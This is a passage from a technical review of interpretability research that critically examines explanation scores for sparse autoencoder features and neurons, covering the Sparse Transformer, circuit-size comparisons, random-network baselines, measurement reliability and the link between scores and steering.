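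The averages also pool SAEs with very different levels of sparsity. The study covered 27 combinations of architecture, layer and site, with five or six sparsity levels each. Since there were 154 SAEs in total, 19 combinations had six levels and eight had five. If scores vary with sparsity, an uneven mix of sparsity levels could produce a small difference between architectures, and the pooled means cannot rule this out.

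In a separate study with human raters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs of each type with an average L0 close to 20, 75 or 150. Five raters judged 405 features and found the three types similarly interpretable. This study controls for sparsity better than the automated comparison does, but SAEs with the same average L0 can still have features with different densities. With 135 features per type, the study could also detect only fairly large differences.

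Neither study provides much evidence about the most common features. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more features that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these features tended to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06% of any dictionary, or at most about 79 features, so a random sample of 1,000 would include fewer than one on average, and the average score would barely reflect them. But in dictionaries with an L0 below 100, 79 such features would account for about eight of the active features on an average token.

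### The Sparse Transformer

In October 2026, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, reported a much larger gap. They trained five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

As in the TopK language models described earlier, later layers receive only the K largest activations on each token. In the main model, every layer has 8,192 neurons and K is 8, which gives a mean density of 0.1%. The dense models have no TopK step.

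The scorer is a form of detection. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the top-activating contexts, then used it to classify 20 new examples, 10 active and 10 "silent". The experimenters drew the active examples with probability proportional to activation strength.

| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 256 neurons per layer | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
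| Dense, equal loss (1,024 neurons) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width (8,192 neurons) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse (8,192 neurons, 8 active) | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The abstract gives the improvement over the equal-loss model as 43%, which understates the sparse model's lead because guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model scores 0.366 above chance, compared with 0.105 for the equal-loss model and 0.167 for the equal-width one. The intervals are far apart, so the choice of 100 neurons is very unlikely to explain the difference. The two baselines also rule out the possibility that the sparse model scored higher merely because it had more neurons or was worse at predicting text.

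But the paper does not define "silent" for dense neurons, and the definition could matter a great deal. Suppose a dense neuron is active on 20% of tokens and the contexts are 20 tokens long (both numbers are invented). If "silent" means inactive on every token, only about 1% of contexts qualify, and they may be unusual text. If it means inactive on one chosen token, about 99% of the "silent" contexts will contain an active token somewhere else, so a model with a perfect description would often answer "active" and be marked wrong. A third possibility is a cut-off above zero, which would count weak activations as silent. For a sparse neuron, any reasonable definition gives nearly the same examples. At a density of 0.1%, for instance, fewer than 2% of the contexts that are inactive on the chosen token would contain an active token somewhere else.

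The active examples may also be easier for sparse neurons. Imagine two neurons whose inputs follow the same standard normal distribution. The dense neuron outputs its input whenever it is positive, and the sparse neuron does so only when the input is in the top 0.1%, above 3.09. If we draw examples in proportion to activation strength, 86% of the dense neuron's examples will have values below 2, while all of the sparse neuron's will be above 3.09. The explainer is given top-activating contexts for both neurons, so the sparse neuron's test examples are much more similar to the ones used to write its explanation.

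The TopK step is part of the network, so an explanation of the sparse neuron doesn't leave out weak activations that later layers use. The test examples are therefore easier partly because the neurons themselves became simpler, which the paper's other evidence also suggests. Korznikov and colleagues examined 20 randomly chosen neurons at high, middle and low activation, and found a specific concept for each. One responds to the moral at the end of a story, most strongly on "lesson" in "learned a hard lesson" and weakly on "that" in "learned that". Some weak activations fit the neuron's concept less well. A neuron that marks the pause before a strange object appears, as in "something strange:", is also weakly active on "it" in "Lily didn't like it".

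They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. A typical dense neuron drew 80% of its associations from about 150 sparse neurons, though this figure partly reflects density, since a neuron that is active on many tokens will overlap with many sparse neurons anyway. One dense neuron mixed body parts, verbs after "they", phrases with "again" and expressions of time. The same computation can therefore run on specific neurons or on mixed ones. The paper has no explanation scores for the dense layer, which would have made a useful comparison because it does nearly the same job as the sparse layer.

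The most informative missing test is to explain the neurons of the equal-width dense model again, keeping only the eight strongest on each token for scoring. If the score stayed near 0.667, sparser examples could not explain the gap. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models, including versions with 8, 16, 32 and 64 active neurons, so other researchers could run this test and plot the score against density.

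### Which readings remain open

The table shows how far the evidence from each comparison supports the three readings of a higher score.

| Comparison | What the experimenters controlled | More accurate explanation | Simpler unit | Easier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features and neurons, Pythia-70M | Thresholds, roughly | Open | Likely in the MLP layer | Less likely there |
| CRATE and GPT-2 | Model size and training, partly | Open | Open | Open, and fits the pattern of scores |
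| JumpReLU and Gated SAEs | Dictionary size | Open | No sign of it in human ratings | Open |
| Sparse Transformer and dense models | Width or loss | Open | Likely | Open |

More accurate explanations are a possible cause of the gap in all of these comparisons, because none of them measured explanation accuracy separately. Using the same explainer for both kinds of unit doesn't rule this out, since it may be better at interpreting examples from one kind. Bai and Ma's change of simulator shows how much a similar difference in ability could matter in the simulation step. People or a stronger model could test the explainer directly by writing new explanations for a sample of both kinds of unit. If the gap closed, the original explainer was the cause.

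The simplest interpretation of the Sparse Transformer results is that its neurons really are easier to describe, but by less than the test scores suggest. The same conclusion is much less certain for CRATE, because its scores are low and its largest gains appear where we would expect density to produce them.

### Comparing circuits instead of scores

OpenAI used circuit size instead of explanation scores to measure the interpretability of its weight-sparse models, in which each neuron connects to only a few dozen others. In one task, the model must close a Python string with the matching type of quotation mark. The circuit for this task first distinguishes single from double quotes, then uses attention to find the opening quote and copy its type to the end. It needs two MLP neurons, five channels of the residual stream, and one attention head in a later layer. Those connections are enough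 to perform the task, and the model fails without them.

OpenAI plotted circuit size against how well each model predicted text. For a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved the trade-off. This plot is more informative than a single average because a model can't appear more interpretable just by becoming less capable.

Circuit size doesn't depend on a simulator or on how many active tokens a test contains, but it does depend on the choice of tasks and on how well the pruning method finds small circuits. A circuit of ten parts may also be harder to understand than one of twenty if each of its parts does something complicated. OpenAI's researchers chose simple tasks by hand. They could only partly explain the circuits for harder behaviours, such as tracking a variable's type, and large parts of the models remain unexplained.

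Korznikov and colleagues also tested circuits in their sparse model by setting all MLP neurons outside a candidate circuit to zero and measuring how much of the correct word's probability remained. In 15 of 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer preserved at least 95% of it, with a median of 12. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat". A small circuit is not always the only one. In another prompt, three neurons preserved 96% of the probability of "mirror", but more than 90% remained when those three were removed.

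The paper reports no circuit sizes for the dense models, so these results don't show that sparse activations made the circuits smaller. A fair comparison would also need a different way to remove neurons, because sparse neurons are usually zero already, while setting thousands of dense neurons to zero could disrupt the model far more.

Korznikov and colleagues used the sparse model to compare dictionaries too, again without explanations. They trained an SAE on the output of one MLP, and a transcoder, which predicts that output from the MLP's input. Since the model's real neurons were known, they could measure how closely each method recovered the vectors those neurons write:

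recovery = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the vector of a real neuron and rⱼ is the vector of a learned feature. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, and the transcoder also scored higher with other sparsity levels and training methods. The SAE's reconstruction error for the output was only 3.8%, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well with features that differ from the network's own. This test works only when researchers know the right units in advance, and it treats the sparse model's neurons as the right ones.

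Circuit size has also changed the comparison between neurons and SAE features in ordinary models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons or SAE features by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top k, and fixed everything else at its average activation. Their measure of success was

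faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb, M is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. If the full model has a preference of 4, the circuit 3.6, and the model with everything fixed 0, faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also checked how much of the preference survived when they fixed the circuit itself and left the rest alone.

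Arora and colleagues found that circuits of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, as few units as circuits of SAE features needed. Earlier studies had found neurons much worse than SAE features, partly because they used the MLP's outputs as their baseline. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before they are combined into its output, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect eliminated the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features.

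"Sparse" here means that few neurons matter for a given behaviour. A neuron could be active on half of all tokens and still belong to a small circuit, so the result doesn't imply that neurons activate as rarely as SAE features. It also doesn't show that neurons are as easy to describe, because Arora and colleagues didn't compare explanation scores. They used existing automated descriptions only to interpret the circuits they had found. In a circuit of 257 neurons for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, then confirmed the roles of most groups of these neurons by changing their activations. Turning one "say a capital" neuron up or down could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence about the selected neurons, but because they were chosen for their descriptions,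 it gives little idea of how well the average description fits.

### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata made a broader case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, a main author of OpenAI's 2023 paper, now argues that researchers misread the early evidence for polysemantic neurons. The essay describes InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This comparison between architectures uses a count of interpretable neurons rather than a simulation score, so the formulas for the correlation don't apply. Density could still influence the count if a sparse neuron's examples look more alike.

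*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts each sign of a neuron's activation separately and estimates that about 90% of these "poles" in language models have one main job. This doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have one job, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two single-purpose poles. Splitting a neuron by sign also changes the unit, and makes each half simpler and sparser than the whole.

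A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), does test descriptions by simulation, as well as by detection and two other methods. It also compares neurons with random directions. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Their evidence for sparsity comes from a pruning test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. When they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks and set the others to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

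This test helps show whether the network still uses the weak activations that a researcher discards when thresholding a unit. If zeroing them barely changes the loss, an explanation of the strong activations covers most of what the network uses, at least for predicting ordinary text. But the pruning rule keeps the strongest neurons on each token, so it doesn't justify scoring a neuron only on the few passages where it is most active. A moderately active neuron can be among the strongest on thousands of tokens.

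inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model had to keep fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number per token rose about twentyfold. Averaged over neurons, the share kept is the same as the mean density. Even after pruning, then, the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model have a mean density of 21.5%, compared with 0.04% for one of the Gemma 2 SAEs described earlier. An explanation score that compared such neurons with SAE features would still face all the problems of unequal density.

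Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, avoided the simulation score in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what each neuron contributes to the model's output. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description, which covers only when it is active, doesn't mention John. Someone studying its inputs could call it polysemantic because passwords and the Gospels have little in common, but the neuron has the same effect in both cases.

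A simulation score can't measure this kind of simplicity. The explanation "promotes the name John" describes the neuron's role better than a list of contexts would, but it would probably score badly because it is a poor guide to when the neuron is active. The two approaches can therefore rank the same neurons differently without either being wrong.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not rule out neurons that contribute one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others. No short description would cover both concepts, so the finding is compatible with low simulation scores for many neurons.

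*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons generally picked out harmful text more reliably than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results are more encouraging than those of the 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL, in which neurons chosen by their explanations changed the model's answers about as often as random ones on most tasks. But Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly and their effects on the output, as well as their automated descriptions, so the improvement can't be credited to better descriptions alone.

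## Random networks and repeated measurement as checks on the comparisons

To show which architecture is more interpretable, explanation scores should be higher for trained networks than for random networks, which have learned nothing, and should stay about the same when the measurement is repeated. Researchers have tested both conditions since 2025. In many settings, random networks scored about as well as trained ones, and the scores varied more with the random choice of passages than with the architecture.

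### Trained and random networks get similar scores

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions. A token's embedding is the vector the model first uses to represent it.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
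|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Step 0 | Random | Pythia's own weights before training |
| Control | New random noise at every token | Trained |

In the re-randomised versions, the random weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace. In the control, a word gets a different vector each time it appears, so the model can't recognise any words.

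The SAEs were TopK SAEs, with 32 features active on each token and 64 times as many features as the model's activation vector has entries. Heap and colleagues trained them on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and tested them, mainly by fuzzing.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Detection results were similar. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic that explanation scores could be used to distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones.

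The gap narrowed as the models grew, but mean density also fell, from 0.1% to 0.012%, because the dictionaries grew from about 33,000 features to about 262,000 while the number active on each token stayed at 32. Heap and colleagues suggest that features become more specific as dictionaries grow, which would make them easier to classify. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of model size.

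Within each model size, however, the trained and random versions had the same mean density, because their SAEs had the same number of features and the same number active. A difference in mean density therefore can't explain why their scores were similar. Few of the architecture comparisons described earlier control density this well.

Fuzzing scores on the 1-billion-parameter model were also similar for much smaller SAEs, which had only four active features per token and twice as many features as activation entries. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately, so the explanation score did not reflect a large difference in how much of the network the features captured.

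### Why a random network has features that are easy to describe

The sampled features suggest that this is because a random network can still carry information about which token it received, and an SAE can find that information. In one re-randomised model, a feature's strongest activations were all on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In a step-0 model, another feature responded to "trainers", whether the word meant people, training equipment or shoes.

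Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses, both based on superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions by having only a few active at once. One is that text already has this sparse structure and random weights preserve it. Suppose an activation vector is

x = Dz + noise

where z is a long list of mostly zero feature strengths and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying x by any weight matrix W gives

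Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Multiplying x by W changes the feature directions but not the feature strengths z. If x is 3 times a "Monday" direction plus 2 times a "shop" direction, Wx is 3 times a new "Monday" direction plus 2 times a new "shop" direction. An SAE trained on Wx could still find both features, unless W maps their directions too close together.

A real network also has nonlinear steps, so the algebra describes only part of what it does. Heap and colleagues also hypothesize that random networks amplify sparse structure or even create it. To test this, they made artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network.

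Before the data passed through the random network, SAEs needed far fewer active features to represent the structured data than to represent the noise with the same accuracy. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the network had made even the noise look sparse. Word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network.

These experiments show that both mechanisms are possible. The control suggests that created sparsity isn't enough for high explanation scores, because an SAE can find features in noise but no explanation predicts them well. The features also have to follow something consistent in the text, such as a token's identity.

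The result may be particular to language, where many useful concepts are rare and correspond to words. Earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data.

### Measuring how abstract a feature is

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Let pᵥ be the share of a feature's total activation, in its strongest passages, that falls on token v. The entropy of this distribution is

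H = −Σ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on the tokens for the seven days of the week has an entropy of log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits.

Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones, where it was generally lower. In the random versions of the largest model, features with higher entropy tended to have lower fuzzing scores. The trained model also had features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, meaning that one description covered activity on many different tokens. This combination is better evidence of learned concepts than a high score alone.

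Entropy alone doesn't measure abstractness. The control had consistently high entropy because its features were active on unrelated tokens. Conversely, the neuron that responds only to financial banks has an entropy of 0, even though it depends on context.

### What the score gets right

Features of a random network may really be easy to describe. A feature that is active only on "Stark" deserves a high score for the same reason the "Monday" neuron did. Heap and colleagues note that an SAE might faithfully interpret the simple computation that a random network performs. The score can be right about the unit without being evidence of what the network learned.

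The features may differ in how simple they are, even though their average scores are similar. Llama described the "Stark" feature as nouns for people or bodies with authority over something, which misses an obvious pattern. A better explainer could raise the random network's scores, so the random network might compare more favourably under the best possible explanations than it does in the measured scores.

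The random network's score shows how high an average can be without any learned computation. Subtracting it from the trained network's score would not isolate learned interpretability, because a trained network also has to represent which token it received, and features that do this are part of how it works. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail to find learned computation in trained models.

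### Partly random dictionaries for trained networks

One can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In their SAEs, an encoder determines when each feature is active, and a decoder holds the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions:

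- In the frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen SAE, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini explained 200 features of each SAE and classified 50 active and 50 inactive passages per feature. With the BatchTopK architecture and an L0 of 160, its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. In the frozen-encoder SAE, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

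The soft-frozen SAE's high score shows that a dictionary can score well even if its decoder directions have stayed fairly close to random ones. It doesn't mean that random patterns of activity are easy to explain, because an explanation score depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and this SAE's encoder is fully trained.

The soft-frozen features could also have learned a good deal while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting directions. Within that limit, a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a cosine similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with it. By comparison, the ordinary SAE in the Sparse Transformer study matched the network's real neurons with an average cosine similarity of 0.465.

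In significance tests by Korznikov and colleagues, fully trained SAEs often outperformed the restricted SAEs that the paper describes as matching them. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 comparisons of how well the single best feature predicted a concept, and 20 of 30 comparisons of how precisely features could edit facts. The explanation scores came from a single run, so nobody knows whether the gap of 0.02 would persist in repeated runs.

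A separate experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features with widely varying densities. Three of the four SAE architectures accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. An average explanation score covers only the features that a dictionary contains, so it can't be used to detect that most of the rare features are missing.

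*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) proposes checking whether the same features reappear after retraining the SAE from a different random start. SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 could also reach high detection scores, but their features did not reappear. This seems to conflict with the idea that random networks mostly yield single-token features, which ought to be easy to find again. Each run may have learned features for different tokens, because the study's main dictionary size was 16,384 and GPT-2's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens.

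Image models have a similar problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations on images labelled with concepts. Only a measure called TAPAScore and the paper's measures of how well features match the labels clearly separated the trained SAEs from both baselines.

Comparison with a random dictionary can also change the conclusion of a study that doesn't score explanations. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the effects of fine-tuning, then repeated the analysis with the same number of random directions, matched to the SAE's average sparsity. The random directions detected the effects about as well, so the paper does not attribute this result to the SAE's learned features.

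### Repeating the measurement

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the same features' scores change when the evaluation changes. They scored features from SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They varied the corpus (the Pile, web text, Wikipedia or program code), the random draw of passages, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) and the wording of the explanation. In a separate experiment, they compared three SAE architectures. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

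Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features reflects stable differences among them. The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the measurement is repeated. If both are 0.04, the ICC is 0.5, the lowest value that van der Ben and colleagues call moderate reliability. They call 0.75 or more good. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

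| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on how an explanation is worded, which is reassuring. The low values for the corpus are harder to judge because a feature's behaviour may really differ between kinds of text. One Pythia feature got an explanation about bacteria and infections on the Pile and one about computer viruses on program code, and both scored well. But the top-scoring features on the Pile also overlapped little with those on another general collection of web text.

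Fuzzing had low reliability throughout, partly because its scores barely differed between features. Its average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Fuzzing agreed well with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, so the problem may be with this version of the test.

Van der Ben and colleagues estimated each source's share of the total variance. For simulation on Pythia-160M, they attribute 59% to the random draw and under 7% to the SAE architecture. Their appendix instead gives 50% and 2%, with 38% for the corpus, 5% for the explainer and 4% for wording. The exact split is therefore uncertain, but in both versions the draw accounts for far more of the variance than the architecture.

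These percentages also depend on the alternatives the researchers chose. Replacing program code with another collection of web text would probably reduce the corpus's share, and comparing more dissimilar SAEs would probably increase the architecture's share. The five shares add up to about 100%, so they leave out stable differences between features.

### Noise and systematic bias

The averages suggest that the 59% reflects something other than random error in each feature's score. For each draw, the program picked 10 passages at random from a feature's 100 strongest. The table gives the mean scores for each model and the simulation scores of Pythia feature 2208.

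| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, feature 2208 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.18 |

Independent errors would mostly cancel out in an average over 239 Pythia features. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average should vary by only about 0.3/√239 = 0.02 between draws. Instead, it ranges from −0.12 to 0.52, and the five draws rank in the same order for both models. Something about each draw must have raised or lowered the scores of many features together.

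Van der Ben and colleagues present feature 2208 as an example of instability because its explanations were nearly identical in all five draws. But only its score in the second draw, 0.73, is far from the Pythia average. Its other four scores are within 0.1 of that average.

A reused random seed could cause such shared shifts. If the program picks the same ranks from every feature's list of passages, strong and weak passages appear in the same order for every feature. Any bias in the scorer, such as giving lower numbers towards the end of a list, would then affect all features in the same way. This is only a guess, but it fits the fact that the averages shifted for simulation and purity, which use the relative strength of activations, and hardly shifted for detection and fuzzing, which do not. Chen found similar problems with reused seeds in two other scoring programs.

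A shared shift can make the ICC negative even if the ranking of features never changes. Suppose one feature scores 0.0 and then 0.6, and another scores 0.2 and then 0.8. The second feature is ahead by 0.2 both times. The usual estimate of the ICC from K repetitions is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (K − 1)W)

where B is K times the variance of the features' averages and W is the mean variance within a feature. Here B is 0.04 and W is 0.18, so the ICC is −0.64. The negative values in the table therefore don't show that rankings were less consistent than chance, as van der Ben and colleagues conclude.

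Different draws moved the average score, and a second measure shows that they also changed which features ranked highest. This measure compares the overlap between two top-ten lists with the overlap expected by chance, and a shift shared by all features doesn't affect it. For simulation on Pythia, lists from different draws overlapped 0.82 times as much as expected by chance, while lists from different wordings overlapped 28 times as much, sharing about seven features out of ten.

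The reshuffling may have happened partly because each score used very little data. If the simulator gave one number per passage, as the printed prompt specifies, a feature's correlation in one draw might have been computed from only ten pairs of numbers. Correlations computed from ten pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of 0.33. The scores of different features within one draw had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35, so much of the difference between features could be due to chance.

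It helps to write a measured score as the sum of four parts:

measured score = true score + constant bias + shift shared within the draw + individual error

Averaging over n features and K draws leaves a standard error of

√(σ²_shift/K + σ²_error/(nK))

plus the whole of the constant bias. The five Pythia averages have a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the individual error is 0.25, one draw of 100 features has a standard error of 0.241, and one draw of 10,000 features still has 0.240. Using 25 draws of 100 features reduces it to 0.048. Testing more features barely helps if all of them share a shift, whereas repeating the draw does.

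Testing two architectures on the same draws can work even better, because a shift that affects both equally cancels out in the difference. An experiment could therefore still detect a real difference between architectures, even though architecture accounts for only a small share of the variance. A single score for one feature is unreliable, but a comparison can use thousands of features and many matched draws.

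More draws make a score more precise, but they do not remove a constant bias that makes it misleading. On ordinary text, a simulator with fixed error rates will still score lower on rarer units, and the centre rule will still score well on Neuronpedia's centred windows.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation over several draws and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They say passing these checks is a minimum condition and does not show that the score is valid. Reporting each draw's average score would also reveal shifts shared across features, which the ICC mixes with error in individual features' scores.

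### Do higher scores predict better steering?

Steering is a practical test of a feature in which the experimenter adds the feature's direction to the model's activations and checks whether the output changes as expected. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares explanation scores with steering for 90 SAEs across three language models, five architectures and six sparsity levels.

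The explanation score was the accuracy of a detection test. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output rated 0 on any of them scored 0.

The study measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Take every pair of SAEs and check whether the one with the higher explanation score also steers better. Ignoring ties,

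τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Over all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the two scores put about 65% of SAE pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The explanation score is therefore a weak guide to which SAE steers better.

The relationship also depended on sparsity. All the SAEs had about 16,000 features, so those with a similar L0 also had a similar mean density.

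| Average L0 | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

The average over the six levels was 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Some of the overall relationship may therefore arise because sparser SAEs do better on both scores. Each row covers just 15 SAEs from three language models, and only the value for an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero.

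The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The gain from selection was almost uncorrelated with the explanation score (τ = −0.07, interval −0.20 to 0.07).

The paper interprets this as a wider gap between interpretability and usefulness, but it compares explanation scores with the percentage gain rather than the final steering score. An SAE that steers badly at first has more room for a large percentage gain. If SAEs with higher explanation scores steer better at first, they will tend to gain less, even if they still steer better after selection.

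We would expect this weak relationship if the explanation score measures only when a feature is active. Steering depends on how the feature's direction affects the output, which the score doesn't measure, as with the "John" neuron. But success at changing a model's output doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the network's own features either. In the fact-editing test by Korznikov and colleagues, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.728 and the fully trained one 0.720.
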